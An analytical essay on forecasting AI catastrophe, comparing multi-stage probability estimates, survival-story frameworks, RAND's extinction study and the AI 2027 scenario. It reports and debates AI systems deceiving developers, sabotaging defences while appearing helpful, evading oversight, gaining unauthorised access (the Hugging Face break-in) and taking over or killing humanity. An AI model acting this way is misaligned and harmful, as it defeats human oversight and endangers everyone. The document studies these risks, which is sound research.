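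Suppose three forecasters each estimate the probability of two stages. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 50% and 50%. The median for each stage is 50%, and these medians multiply to 25%. But multiplying each forecaster's own two estimates gives 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median product is 9%. If they had instead given 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%, the medians would multiply to 4%, while the median product would be 18%.

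We therefore have to compare each forecaster's overall estimate with that person's own stage estimates. Good Judgment's survey described the fallacy and asked forecasters whether their estimate differed "significantly from the probability" they would have given directly, and if so, in which direction.

For about a dozen of the 21 forecasters, the overall estimate equals the product of their stage estimates, allowing for rounding. They probably calculated it, so it doesn't show what they would have guessed directly. Several others gave higher overall estimates than their stages imply. One AI expert's stage estimates multiply to 0.4%, but the expert's overall estimate was 15%. One non-expert gave a lower overall estimate, 12%, than the 16% their stages imply.

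The largest relative gap may come from a misunderstanding. Another AI expert gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall, but the expert's six numbers multiply to 0.007%. The last few numbers make more sense if the expert was estimating the chance of reaching each stage at all, rather than the chance of reaching it given the earlier ones. If so, the expert's real view was close to 5%, and the 0.007% comes from wrongly multiplying unconditional probabilities.

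### A different question and a higher number

The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential because of a loss of control over it. This isn't directly comparable with their 1%, because they thought AGI by 2070 only 40% likely. Multiplying the 6% and 40% medians gives about 2.4%, which is only a rough guide for the reason just given. The 6% also covers the period up to 2200, and the question did not require the AI to have sought power. The systems in Carlsmith's first premise aren't quite AGI either, since the superforecasters gave them an 80% chance of being possible by 2070, compared with 40% for AGI existing by then.

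Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much their record on shorter-term questions should count on this one. But he recognised that if higher estimates from them would have worried him more, lower ones should worry him at least a little less. The same rule applies to a search for a concrete path.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a separate tournament. Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had four months to discuss their views, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's mind. One participant later said that their group hardly argued at all. If that was common, the tournament is weak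 evidence about whether good arguments could have brought the sides together.

### When the first premises come true

Suppose that people can now build the systems Carlsmith described and have strong incentives to do so. The first two premises then have a probability of 100%, and his other numbers give

40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 10%.

So someone who accepted all his numbers in 2021 should double their estimate without changing their mind about anything else.

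The same update changes the reviewers' estimates by very different amounts. Wallace gave no number for the final premise, but his estimated chance of disempowerment would rise from about 2% to 21%. The estimate of the anonymous reviewer who also started at 2% would rise only to 5%, and the superforecasters' final medians would give 0.3%. A low estimate is much more sensitive to this update if it depends on slow progress than if it depends on people's ability to contain a failure.

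As of late 2026, 65% looks too low for the first premise. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July planned together and gained access nobody had given them. People can still argue about whether such agents beat the best humans at enough of the tasks Carlsmith had in mind, which include scientific research, engineering, hacking and persuasion.

Treating the first two premises as true doesn't change the probabilities of the later ones in this calculation, because Carlsmith had already assumed the first two when he estimated the rest. But his estimates cover every way those two premises could come true by 2070. We would now know which way it happened, and that might change the later probabilities.

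One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about alignment was that fifty years is a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, most of that time is gone, and there are more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong. But current systems understand ordinary instructions better than many people expected, which is a reason to lower the probability that alignment is difficult.

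The Hugging Face attack could raise or lower the estimate. Carlsmith expected early failures to prompt better safeguards. If developers respond well to this one, high-impact failures become less likely, but if similar attacks continue, his expectation looks too optimistic.

The updated estimate of 10% is only a starting point, because it depends on the probabilities assigned to individual stages. If we raise alignment difficulty to 50% and high-impact failures to 75%, the estimate rises to 14%. If we lower them to 30% and 55%, it falls to 6%.

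Wallace's review shows most clearly why estimates for later premises can change. He suspected that people would need to understand an AI's goals to build one at all, which is a reason to think alignment won't be much harder than building the system. If companies build these systems without understanding their goals, that reason disappears, and his 30% estimate for alignment difficulty should go up.

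### Where the critics attack

Carlsmith's premises also make it easier to see what his critics reject. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses them to sort the objections. Some critics doubt that anyone will build powerful enough systems by 2070. Others say that humanity could lose power in some senses without a catastrophe, or that a future without humans might not be catastrophic, for instance because wiser beings would replace us.

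Thorstad attacks the arguments for alignment difficulty and for high-impact power-seeking. Both usually rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because it is useful for so many goals. He objects that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that anyone predicting catastrophe must show that many AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

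He agrees that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree, but a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned and harmless. As evidence that dangerous misalignment is not inevitable, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

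This is good evidence that language models will not misunderstand a request as badly as the machines in older thought experiments. But it is weaker evidence about what they will do, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why people shouldn't break into other people's computers.

Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues implies, roughly, that agents tend to prefer choices that keep more options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room with three possible outcomes. If we pick its favourite of the four outcomes at random, it will be in the room three times out of four, so most possible sets of preferences favour avoiding shutdown.

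Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most sets of preferences favour going there. Developers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If this seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that the states are all much alike, then counting states is not a good way to predict what an agent will do.

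He adds that developers do not choose an AI's preferences at random. He himself, for example, values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Being able to imagine those values reversed doesn't mean he was lucky not to grow up that way. To show that an AI could easily acquire dangerous preferences, someone has to explain how training would produce them.

Even if all this is right, Carlsmith's argument may need less than Thorstad demands. The premise about high-impact failures requires only that some deployed systems seek power, so most of them could be harmless. And many systems together can disempower humanity even if none of them has the goal of ruling the world.

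It is also unclear how far the criticism should lower anyone's estimate. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not establish the danger, which does not show that the danger is absent. Readers he convinces should move back towards what they thought before hearing those arguments. If that reduced a reader's probability for alignment difficulty from Carlsmith's 40% to 10%, the original estimate would fall from about 5% to 1.3%. To justify the 0.1% he gave as a reviewer, Thorstad would need positive evidence that alignment is not much harder than building the systems.

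## Does the picture change if survival is what needs explaining?

Carlsmith's six premises describe what has to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and survival covers every other outcome. Some writers instead ask what has to happen for humanity to survive. The two probabilities must add to 100%, so a consistent forecaster would get the same answer either way. Real forecasters may not, because people tend to judge an outcome more probable when someone lists ways it could come about. The choice of question also affects which side has to supply the details.

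In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares argued that survival is a narrow target and that catastrophe fills most of the space of possible futures. He was answering people who kept asking how he could be so sure of catastrophe, which they saw as the narrow target. He put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI "in our lifetimes" above 90%. He left out deliberate misuse because he was fairly optimistic about anyone who had managed everything else on his list of what survival requires.

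The list has about fifteen conditions, in three groups:

- The world has to give someone the chance. There must be a way to use an early AGI to stop anyone from destroying the world, and a leading organisation must know about it and accept it. That organisation also needs enough time, which probably means that it is years ahead of its rivals or that all of them are cautious and friendly. No government can blunder in and prevent the rescue.
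- Researchers have to solve alignment. They need a central part in building the system, and they must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Either many people can work on the problems at once, or the researchers need a great deal of time. They must do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- The organisation has to behave well. Its staff must care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and notice warning signs. They must not split into rival groups, leak the technology or give away the insights behind their lead.

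A forecaster can be fairly hopeful about every condition and still expect catastrophe. If each of fifteen conditions has an 86% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 10%.

### The same fallacy in reverse?

Soares had warned other people about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he expected readers to accuse him of committing it in reverse. He agreed that his conditions are correlated. An organisation or civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He wrote that his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence, however long the list gets.

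But he thought that chance was small. As evidence, he said the US government had responded to COVID by banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. He also thought most alignment research was not even aimed at the lethal problems.

We can test this answer with made-up numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will be competent about AGI, in which case each of the fifteen conditions has a 97% chance of holding. If humanity is incompetent, each has a 70% chance. The chance of survival is then

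0.1 × 0.97¹⁵ + 0.9 × 0.7¹⁵ ≈ 6.8%.

Someone who ignored the common cause would give each condition its average chance of 72.7%, multiply fifteen of those, and get a 0.8% chance that all of them hold. So Soares is right that correlation improves humanity's odds and that his estimate can still hold, since the probability of catastrophe is still 93%.

Nearly all of the 6.8% chance of survival comes from the worlds where humanity is competent. If the chance of competence were 30%, survival would be 19%, and if it were 50%, survival would be 32%. With these numbers, catastrophe stays above 90% only if the chance of competence is below about 15%. The long list therefore matters much less than it seems, and the argument depends mainly on one judgement about how well people will handle AGI. Soares makes much the same point, naming a rapid rise in competence about AGI as the one known factor that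 could overturn his whole argument.

The evidence he gives for that judgement is thin. Governments made serious mistakes during the pandemic, but effective vaccines were in use before the end of 2020. Competence also varies between institutions, so a government's mishandling of testing is some evidence of how governments will regulate AI, but weaker evidence of whether a company's researchers can solve a technical problem.

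Anyone who accepts the common-cause answer should expect to change their mind quickly if early conditions are met. With the same numbers, if the first nine conditions came true, the chance that humanity is competent would rise from 10% to 68%, and the chance of survival from about 7% to 60%. Yudkowsky applied this test to Silver's forecast about Trump. A pessimist who would still expect catastrophe after nine successes is relying on some reason other than general incompetence.

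### Are the conditions necessary?

Some entries may also be less demanding than they look. One critic put the chance that a suitable strategy for using an early AGI exists at more than 95%, assuming everything else goes well, and thought alignment researchers already had the role in AI development that Soares asks for.

Other conditions can substitute for one another. Soares concedes that a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation or poor coordination between countries. This kind of substitution also weakened the ten-step estimate for transformative AGI. Soares adds that people might avoid the alignment problem altogether, for instance by learning to copy human minds onto computers first. He is pessimistic about this, but says it sets a minimum for the chance of survival.

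In a comment on the post, titotal objected that Soares had left out a premise. The list shows how people might fail to make AGI safe, but catastrophe also requires that an early hostile AI would then defeat humanity. Soares had assumed, without saying so, that this was close to certain. If failing to meet the conditions led to catastrophe only half the time, a 7% chance of meeting them all would give a 53% chance of survival.

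Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defended the missing premise by arguing that human intelligence is easy to surpass. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, took about three days to surpass what people had learned in some 2,500 years of study. This is good evidence that machines can far surpass people at a task, but Go players start on equal terms, and titotal's chess games against Stockfish showed how much a large enough handicap matters.

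### Avoiding catastrophe and reaching safety

The goal behind the list is also more ambitious than getting through the next few decades. Soares asks for a use of AGI that ends the danger by preventing anyone from destroying the world. A forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report made a related complaint about its framing. The forecaster wanted people to ask how likely humanity is to reach a "win condition" with AI, which in strategy board games means a position from which a player can be fairly confident of winning. The forecaster thought that asking only about catastrophe biases estimates downwards.

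The suggested reason is that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine a single system or set of systems trying to take over. Readers then find it harder to keep in mind that there might be many developers, and that every one of them has to avoid building a system that succeeds. Carlsmith replied that asking about a near-ideal future was too broad for his report, because it would bring in misuse, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a state in which nobody deploys AI that disempowers people.

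The complaint seems right about long periods. If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37%. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%. Over the long run, whether the risk keeps falling matters more than whether it is small today.

The world can fail to reach lasting safety by some date without suffering a catastrophe. Someone who gives a 20% chance to lasting safety by 2070 might give 15% to catastrophe and 65% to a world that has avoided catastrophe but is still exposed to danger. A forecaster who counts that 65% as catastrophe will put the risk at 80% instead of 15%.

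People's other beliefs may also affect their estimates more than the choice of framing does. Despite the complaint, the same forecaster used Carlsmith's six premises and got 30%, about six times Carlsmith's original answer.

### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) gives the most systematic version of the question about survival. It starts from two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these premises is false. The paper describes four ways this could happen and calls each one a survival story.

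In a technical plateau, science never finds a way to make AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI exists but has goals that keep it from destroying us. In the oversight story, some powerful systems have the goal of destroying us, but people can reliably detect them and switch them off.

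The philosophers say they want to put the burden of proof on people who doubt the danger. Sceptics would have to explain how humanity survives, rather than criticise other people's accounts of how it is destroyed. By "survives" they mean that for a few thousand years humanity avoids extinction, a drastic fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count AI taking political control as destruction if it leaves people free in their private lives, so in that respect destruction is a narrower outcome than AI catastrophe.

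Cappelen and colleagues raise separate problems for each story. A technical plateau would have to last even if AI learns to improve AI, and rule out danger from millions of systems that are only about as clever as people. Wiblin noted signs in 2026 that AI was starting to build itself, which makes this story harder to believe now.

A ban would need worldwide agreement among rivals who each gain by continuing to develop AI. The paper suggests that an accident is the most likely way to get one. The Three Mile Island accident held back nuclear power in the United States even though it injured nobody, but cars kill over a million people a year and no country has banned them. None of the paper's historical examples has restrained a technology for anything close to a thousand years.

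Alignment requires less than it might seem to, since an AI that is indifferent to humanity might leave us alone. But companies want AI workers that help them beat their competitors, and powerful systems might compete with people for resources or resist human control. If an indifferent AI left for space, its makers would try to build another that stayed and did useful work.

Oversight has to work for a very long time. A human checking an AI's decisions can make a mistake, and a shutdown switch can fail. If safety measures left a risk of 0.01% a year, and the years were independent, the total risk over 3,000 years would still be 26%. Developers might also respond to better oversight by building more powerful systems, until the danger was as great as before.

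The philosophers estimate the probability of destruction by multiplying together the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They do this for five imaginary forecasters. The first four rows show the chance that each story succeeds if the ones above it fail.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
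| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (The paper says that the optimist thinks survival 6,561 times more likely, which is a slip. The optimist gives survival 99.99% and the pessimist 34%, so the real ratio is about three.)

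Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable and that the risk is at least about 5%. Even someone who gives an 80% chance to either kind of plateau needs at least a 75% chance of survival through alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%. They call this a strong attitude, but giving each of those two stories a 50% chance is enough to reach 75%. A forecaster who gave each of the four stories 55% would put the risk of destruction at 4%, and one who gave each 69% would put it at just under 1%. The argument rules out complacency, but a sceptic can estimate the risk at 1% without extreme confidence in any one story.

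### A product of four failures

This method is itself a multi-stage estimate, because destruction requires four failures in a row. Each extra survival story adds a stage and lowers the estimated chance of destruction. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve every number in the bottom row. Soares also begins by asking how humanity could survive. But while Cappelen and colleagues require only one success, Soares thinks nearly everything on his list has to go right, so each entry he adds makes survival less likely.

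A common cause therefore makes their answer worse instead of better. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds each story has a 90% chance of failing, and in the other half a 10% chance. The average for each story is 50%, as it is for the moderate optimist. But the chance that all four fail is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%,

which is more than five times the moderate optimist's 6.25%.

The paper's formula is correct because it uses conditional probabilities, but people find these hard to estimate. In this example, as with the candidate who may appeal unusually to voters, each result changes the odds of the next, and oversight has a 90% chance of failing once the other three stories have failed. The moderate optimist can still give oversight a 50% chance, but that must be its chance in a world where science met no barrier, nobody agreed on a ban and the AIs turned out hostile. People in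 such a world have probably already been careless or unlucky.

The chance that two safeguards both fail has limits, even when no one knows how the safeguards depend on each other. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the standard ones. The chance is at most the smaller of the two separate chances of failure, and at least their sum minus 100%, or zero if that is negative. If each safeguard fails half the time, the chance that both fail is between 0% and 50%. Adding more safeguards does not necessarily help. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time have a 10% chance of all failing if they always fail together, compared with one in ten billion if they are independent.

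Dependence between the stories can also reduce the danger. If AI systems are visibly badly aligned, they may cause accidents that lead to a ban, so a failure of alignment would make a cultural plateau more likely. Cappelen and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody feels the need for a ban. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. We can't tell in general whether linking the stories raises or lowers the risk, although shared carelessness seems the more obvious link.

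### Sceptics ask for details too

Cappelen and colleagues ask optimists to answer the challenges story by story, but say they will not focus on exactly how AI would destroy humanity. Rory Svarc objects to something like this in a published reply, *Defending Alignment*. Nation-states have goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but Svarc says these facts alone do not seriously challenge the view that nation-states won't destroy humanity. A serious challenge would have to describe a concrete mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and leaders who might use them. Svarc asks for a similar account of how conflict with AI would destroy humanity.

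In *Responses to Critics* (2025), Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never claimed to prove alignment would fail. Their challenges only have to make its success less likely. They add that states deter one another because their powers are roughly comparable, which might not be true of people and a superintelligence.

This is a fair defence of a modest claim, since lowering a probability takes less detail than establishing that something will happen. But Svarc demands the same thing that the philosophers demanded of sceptics, and the demand is just as reasonable. An argument that starts from survival stories still needs a story of destruction, to support its premise that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something stops it.

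### Upper and lower bounds

In another reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the four stories may not cover every way to survive. Many superhuman AI systems, some or all misaligned and outside human control, might stop one another from taking over. Humanity would then survive even though AI never plateaued and nobody oversaw the systems in any ordinary sense. Similarly, Dung says, no person has yet destroyed humanity because nobody can do it alone and large groups find it hard to coordinate.

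Listing survival stories overestimates the risk if any are missed, so Dung treats the result as an upper bound. The usual method, which Carlsmith uses, lists ways to reach catastrophe and gives a lower bound, because missing some would underestimate the risk. Dung recommends using both methods to find a range. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

Comparing the two arguments would be a useful check on a single forecaster's estimates. Someone who gives Carlsmith's argument 10%, as the updated calculation does, and gives each survival story 50% has a lower bound of 10% on the probability of catastrophe and an upper bound of 6.25%. Those bounds can't both be right if they refer to the same kind of catastrophe. The conflict is worse because Carlsmith's argument stops at 2070, while the survival stories have to hold for thousands of years.

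Dung argues that a catch-all entry for "every other way to survive" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method in principle gives an upper bound on the risk, and they are willing to add a world of many AIs as a fifth story. But they doubt they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare the method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. They think it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason.

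The comparison makes their list seem more reliable than it is, because people have been to many parties but nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superhuman AI. Even car mechanics tended to overlook faults that a diagram left out.

Dung's bounds allow for missing stories, but they are guaranteed only if all the other probabilities are right. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four stories a 50% chance and overlooks the common cause in the earlier example, so that the four really have a 33% chance of failing together. Suppose the forecaster also misses a fifth story, which would save humanity 30% of the time when the other four fail. The true risk is then 23%, but the supposed upper bound is 6.25%. Similarly, Carlsmith's answer is a lower bound only if his probabilities for the six premises aren't too high overall, and Thorstad thinks that some of them are far too high.

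The upper bound also assumes that one successful story is enough. Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, questions this in a reply about risks that build up gradually. Before a financial crisis, many banks may slowly reduce their reserves until a shock the system could once have absorbed brings it down. Fairly weak AI systems might make armies, markets and governments fragile in a similar way, so a technical plateau would not end the danger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if AI could destroy humanity this way, there was no technical plateau, because a plateau means that AI never becomes powerful enough to do so. This definition keeps the model consistent, but it makes a technical plateau less likely than if the term only meant that AI stops improving.

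### One project or fifty?

The chance of survival also depends on whether we consider one AI project or all of them. One writer estimated the risk from the first AGI at about 5% by multiplying four probabilities: a 35% chance that it would have the kind of goals that could give it reasons to take over, a 25% chance that its makers would then fail to align it, a 75% chance that it would get access to the outside world, and an 80% chance that it would be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. But the writer put the total risk at about 25%, because many more projects would follow and any one of them could cause a catastrophe.

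So the risk is conjunctive for one project, which has to go wrong in several ways, and disjunctive across many, since one disaster is enough. If 50 independent projects each have a 2% risk, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Someone can think that each project will almost certainly be safe and still think that catastrophe is more likely than not.

The total risk is much lower if the projects' failures share a cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone's alignment methods have the same hidden flaw. Each project has a 20% risk of catastrophe if the flaw exists and no risk otherwise. The average risk is still 2% per project, but the total across all 50 is only about 10%, because a catastrophe is almost certain if the methods are flawed but can only happen once.

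Shared causes therefore lower the chance of survival when only one of several safeguards needs to work, and raise it when every one of many projects needs to be safe. Correlation between AI risks is not by itself a reason to raise or lower the estimate.

Later projects might also be safer than the first. If the first project carries a 2% risk and each one after it is 10% less risky than the last, the total risk from 50 projects is 18%. The writer expected alignment to improve with practice and with help from earlier systems, but worried that later developers would be less careful than the leading laboratories. The total depends heavily on how many careless developers can get the technology.

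It is also unclear what counts as a project. Fifty projects could be 50 companies, or five companies that each release ten models. If the 2% risk applied to each company instead of each model, the five companies would have a total risk of about 10%. A forecaster has to choose the unit before estimating its risk, because 2% for a single model and 2% for everything a company will ever build are very different claims.

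## What happened when people supplied a concrete path to catastrophe?

In September 2026 Axios asked how AI would kill us all, "exactly", and answered that people could either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Neither path is concrete, because both leave out the steps a sceptic doubts. A few people have supplied much more detail. The think tank RAND examined three technologies that might kill everyone, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a story of AI taking over, with dates for its events, and Yudkowsky and Soares included an extinction scenario in their book.

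Critics attacked all of these scenarios, sometimes for failing at something the authors had not attempted. A scenario can show that an outcome is possible, which requires only one path where every step could happen, however unlikely that path is. It can forecast events, in which case its steps have to be likely and events can prove it wrong. Or it can help planners find weak points, as a fire drill does. A drill that assumes a blocked staircase is useful if it reveals that nobody knows where the other exit is, even if the staircase is never blocked.

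### RAND's attempt to prove itself wrong

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, is about whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans*. He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would refute it. A scenario in which civilisation collapsed but some people survived would not count.

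They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population.

Engineered diseases were harder to dismiss. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. Some communities would also isolate themselves, so an AI would need another way to reach them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk but said they "cannot rule out the possibility".

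The team also considered deliberately heating the planet. They thought people could survive ordinary climate change by moving, to the poles if necessary, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", and said it was unclear what AI would contribute.

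In all three cases, the AI would need to aim for extinction, control key physical systems, keep running without human maintenance, and persuade and deceive people well enough to get help and avoid detection. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it.

Whether the hypothesis survived depends on what it means for AI to be the threat. The team found a physical way to make the Earth uninhabitable, which refutes the claim that nothing could kill everyone. But it did not show that AI would make this much easier, so a sceptic can still argue that AI adds little to the dangers people already pose. The team did most of its calculations for one technology at a time, though it points out that an attacker could combine several, so that no single one would have to reach everybody. It also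 notes that a small surviving population might die out in the next natural disaster.

### "Name a counterexample"

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that warns about such dangers, responded in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three technologies. It also objected, as in the chess argument, that the researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves, and so were searching for a path only a better planner would see.

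A reader answered that the critics should have started by naming a strategy that RAND had missed, since even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. This is a fair request, because a single good example would have refuted RAND's hypothesis. Critics who believe that no human could find the path can't supply an example, so they can only call the study uninformative.

The Observatory made the better argument that an AI would not need to kill everyone to win. Conquerors usually take control by breaking their opponents' ability to resist. The Observatory's example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people before the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. A reply to the reader added that the AI could order some people to kill others, or give a few people a false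 reason to build weapons.

These answers describe a method, but only for an AI that already controls the population, and a sceptic doubts that an AI would get that far. The Rotterdam figure also understates what it took to make the Netherlands surrender, because a German army had already invaded the country. Most Dutch people could expect to survive an occupation, whereas people who thought an AI meant to kill them would have less reason to give up. Still, the Observatory is right that RAND answered a narrow question. A permanent loss of control is an AI catastrophe even if nobody dies, and we can't infer from the number of people who would survive a nuclear war who would govern them.

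### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over coding and then AI research, and become superintelligent over the course of 2027. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain wrongly believes that it has solved alignment. Its AI wins the trust of business and political leaders, fills the countryside with factories and solar panels, and kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. In the other ending, the United States slows down to make the AI's reasoning understandable, and humanity survives. The race ending meets one of RAND's requirements, because the AI attacks only after it has a robot economy that can maintain it.

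*AI 2027* was meant partly as a forecast. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that it described the future that seemed most likely to the team, although the real one would probably be quite different. The two claims are consistent. Suppose a story has twenty turning points and follows the likelier branch at each, with a 70% chance of being right every time. The chance that the whole story is right is about 0.08%, yet every other combination of branches is even less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, so the team aimed to be as plausible as it could at that level of detail.

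Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median date for the explosion in AI capabilities had moved to 2028 by the time the team published. They kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely single year, and because rewriting everything would have been annoying. Other members of the team expected the explosion later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed, so the team thought progress would probably be slower. The title is easy to misread as the team's central estimate.

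They also wanted the story to be useful for planning. The scenario's introduction, reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Article*, compares it to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. Writing out the full scenario made them notice questions they had missed, and concrete predictions would let people check years later who had been right.

### Do the defenders stand still?

Many critics disputed how fast events move in *AI 2027*, but Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputed the ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Since *AI 2027* predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, he thinks people in 2030 would also have far better protection against disease. He also argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories, the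 second strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings.

He suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, which multiply to 18. He estimates that together they would cut spread by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, enough to stop even measles, but that is true only near the top of his range. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so after a tenfold cut each case would still cause more than one new case. The factors also overlap, since clean air in offices matters less if infected people are already staying at home.

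But Buterin's argument can work even if people would not win outright. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it.

He admits that his defences also require that the AI doesn't already control local security forces everywhere, can't hack every defence at once, and can't persuade people that they don't need defences. He thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage over hackers, because developers can use the same AI to find their bugs before releasing a program. If a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he says, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the authors imagine.

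Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular attack, but he did not expect such an AI to exist. In AI 2027's race ending, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the AIs in charge of building the defences are also planning the attack. They could fund many impressive safety projects and neglect the few that would stop them. He also feared that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would lose.

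In the discussion, Tom Davidson doubted that six months would matter much when installing physical equipment takes years. He proposed that a company ask its AI and some human experts separately for the fifty most promising defences. If the experts had a great idea the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo answered that outside experts could already list ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, and OpenAI would probably not be doing the best ten. He said nobody would treat that as proof of bad intentions, and he thought worried employees would have the same trouble convincing their colleagues that an AI had bad intentions.

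Yudkowsky replied in the same thread by questioning whether people prepare at all. If defensive AI stays ahead, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of delusions other AIs have encouraged, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even Covid had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. These examples give good reason to doubt that people would install Buterin's defences in time, but not that the defences would work if installed.

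Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the story, which he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep short and simple. He could imagine something more like a war than a single clean strike, though he still expected humanity to lose. Buterin's objection therefore succeeds against part of the forecast, but it does not show that the ending is impossible, because people would have few of the defences he describes if every leading AI were hostile and they all cooperated. The exchange was also useful for planning because it showed the value of watching whether trustworthy AIs stay close behind the leader.

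### How the dated claims stand in late 2026

The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that progress on what it could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard coding test by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
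| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | By June | By October |
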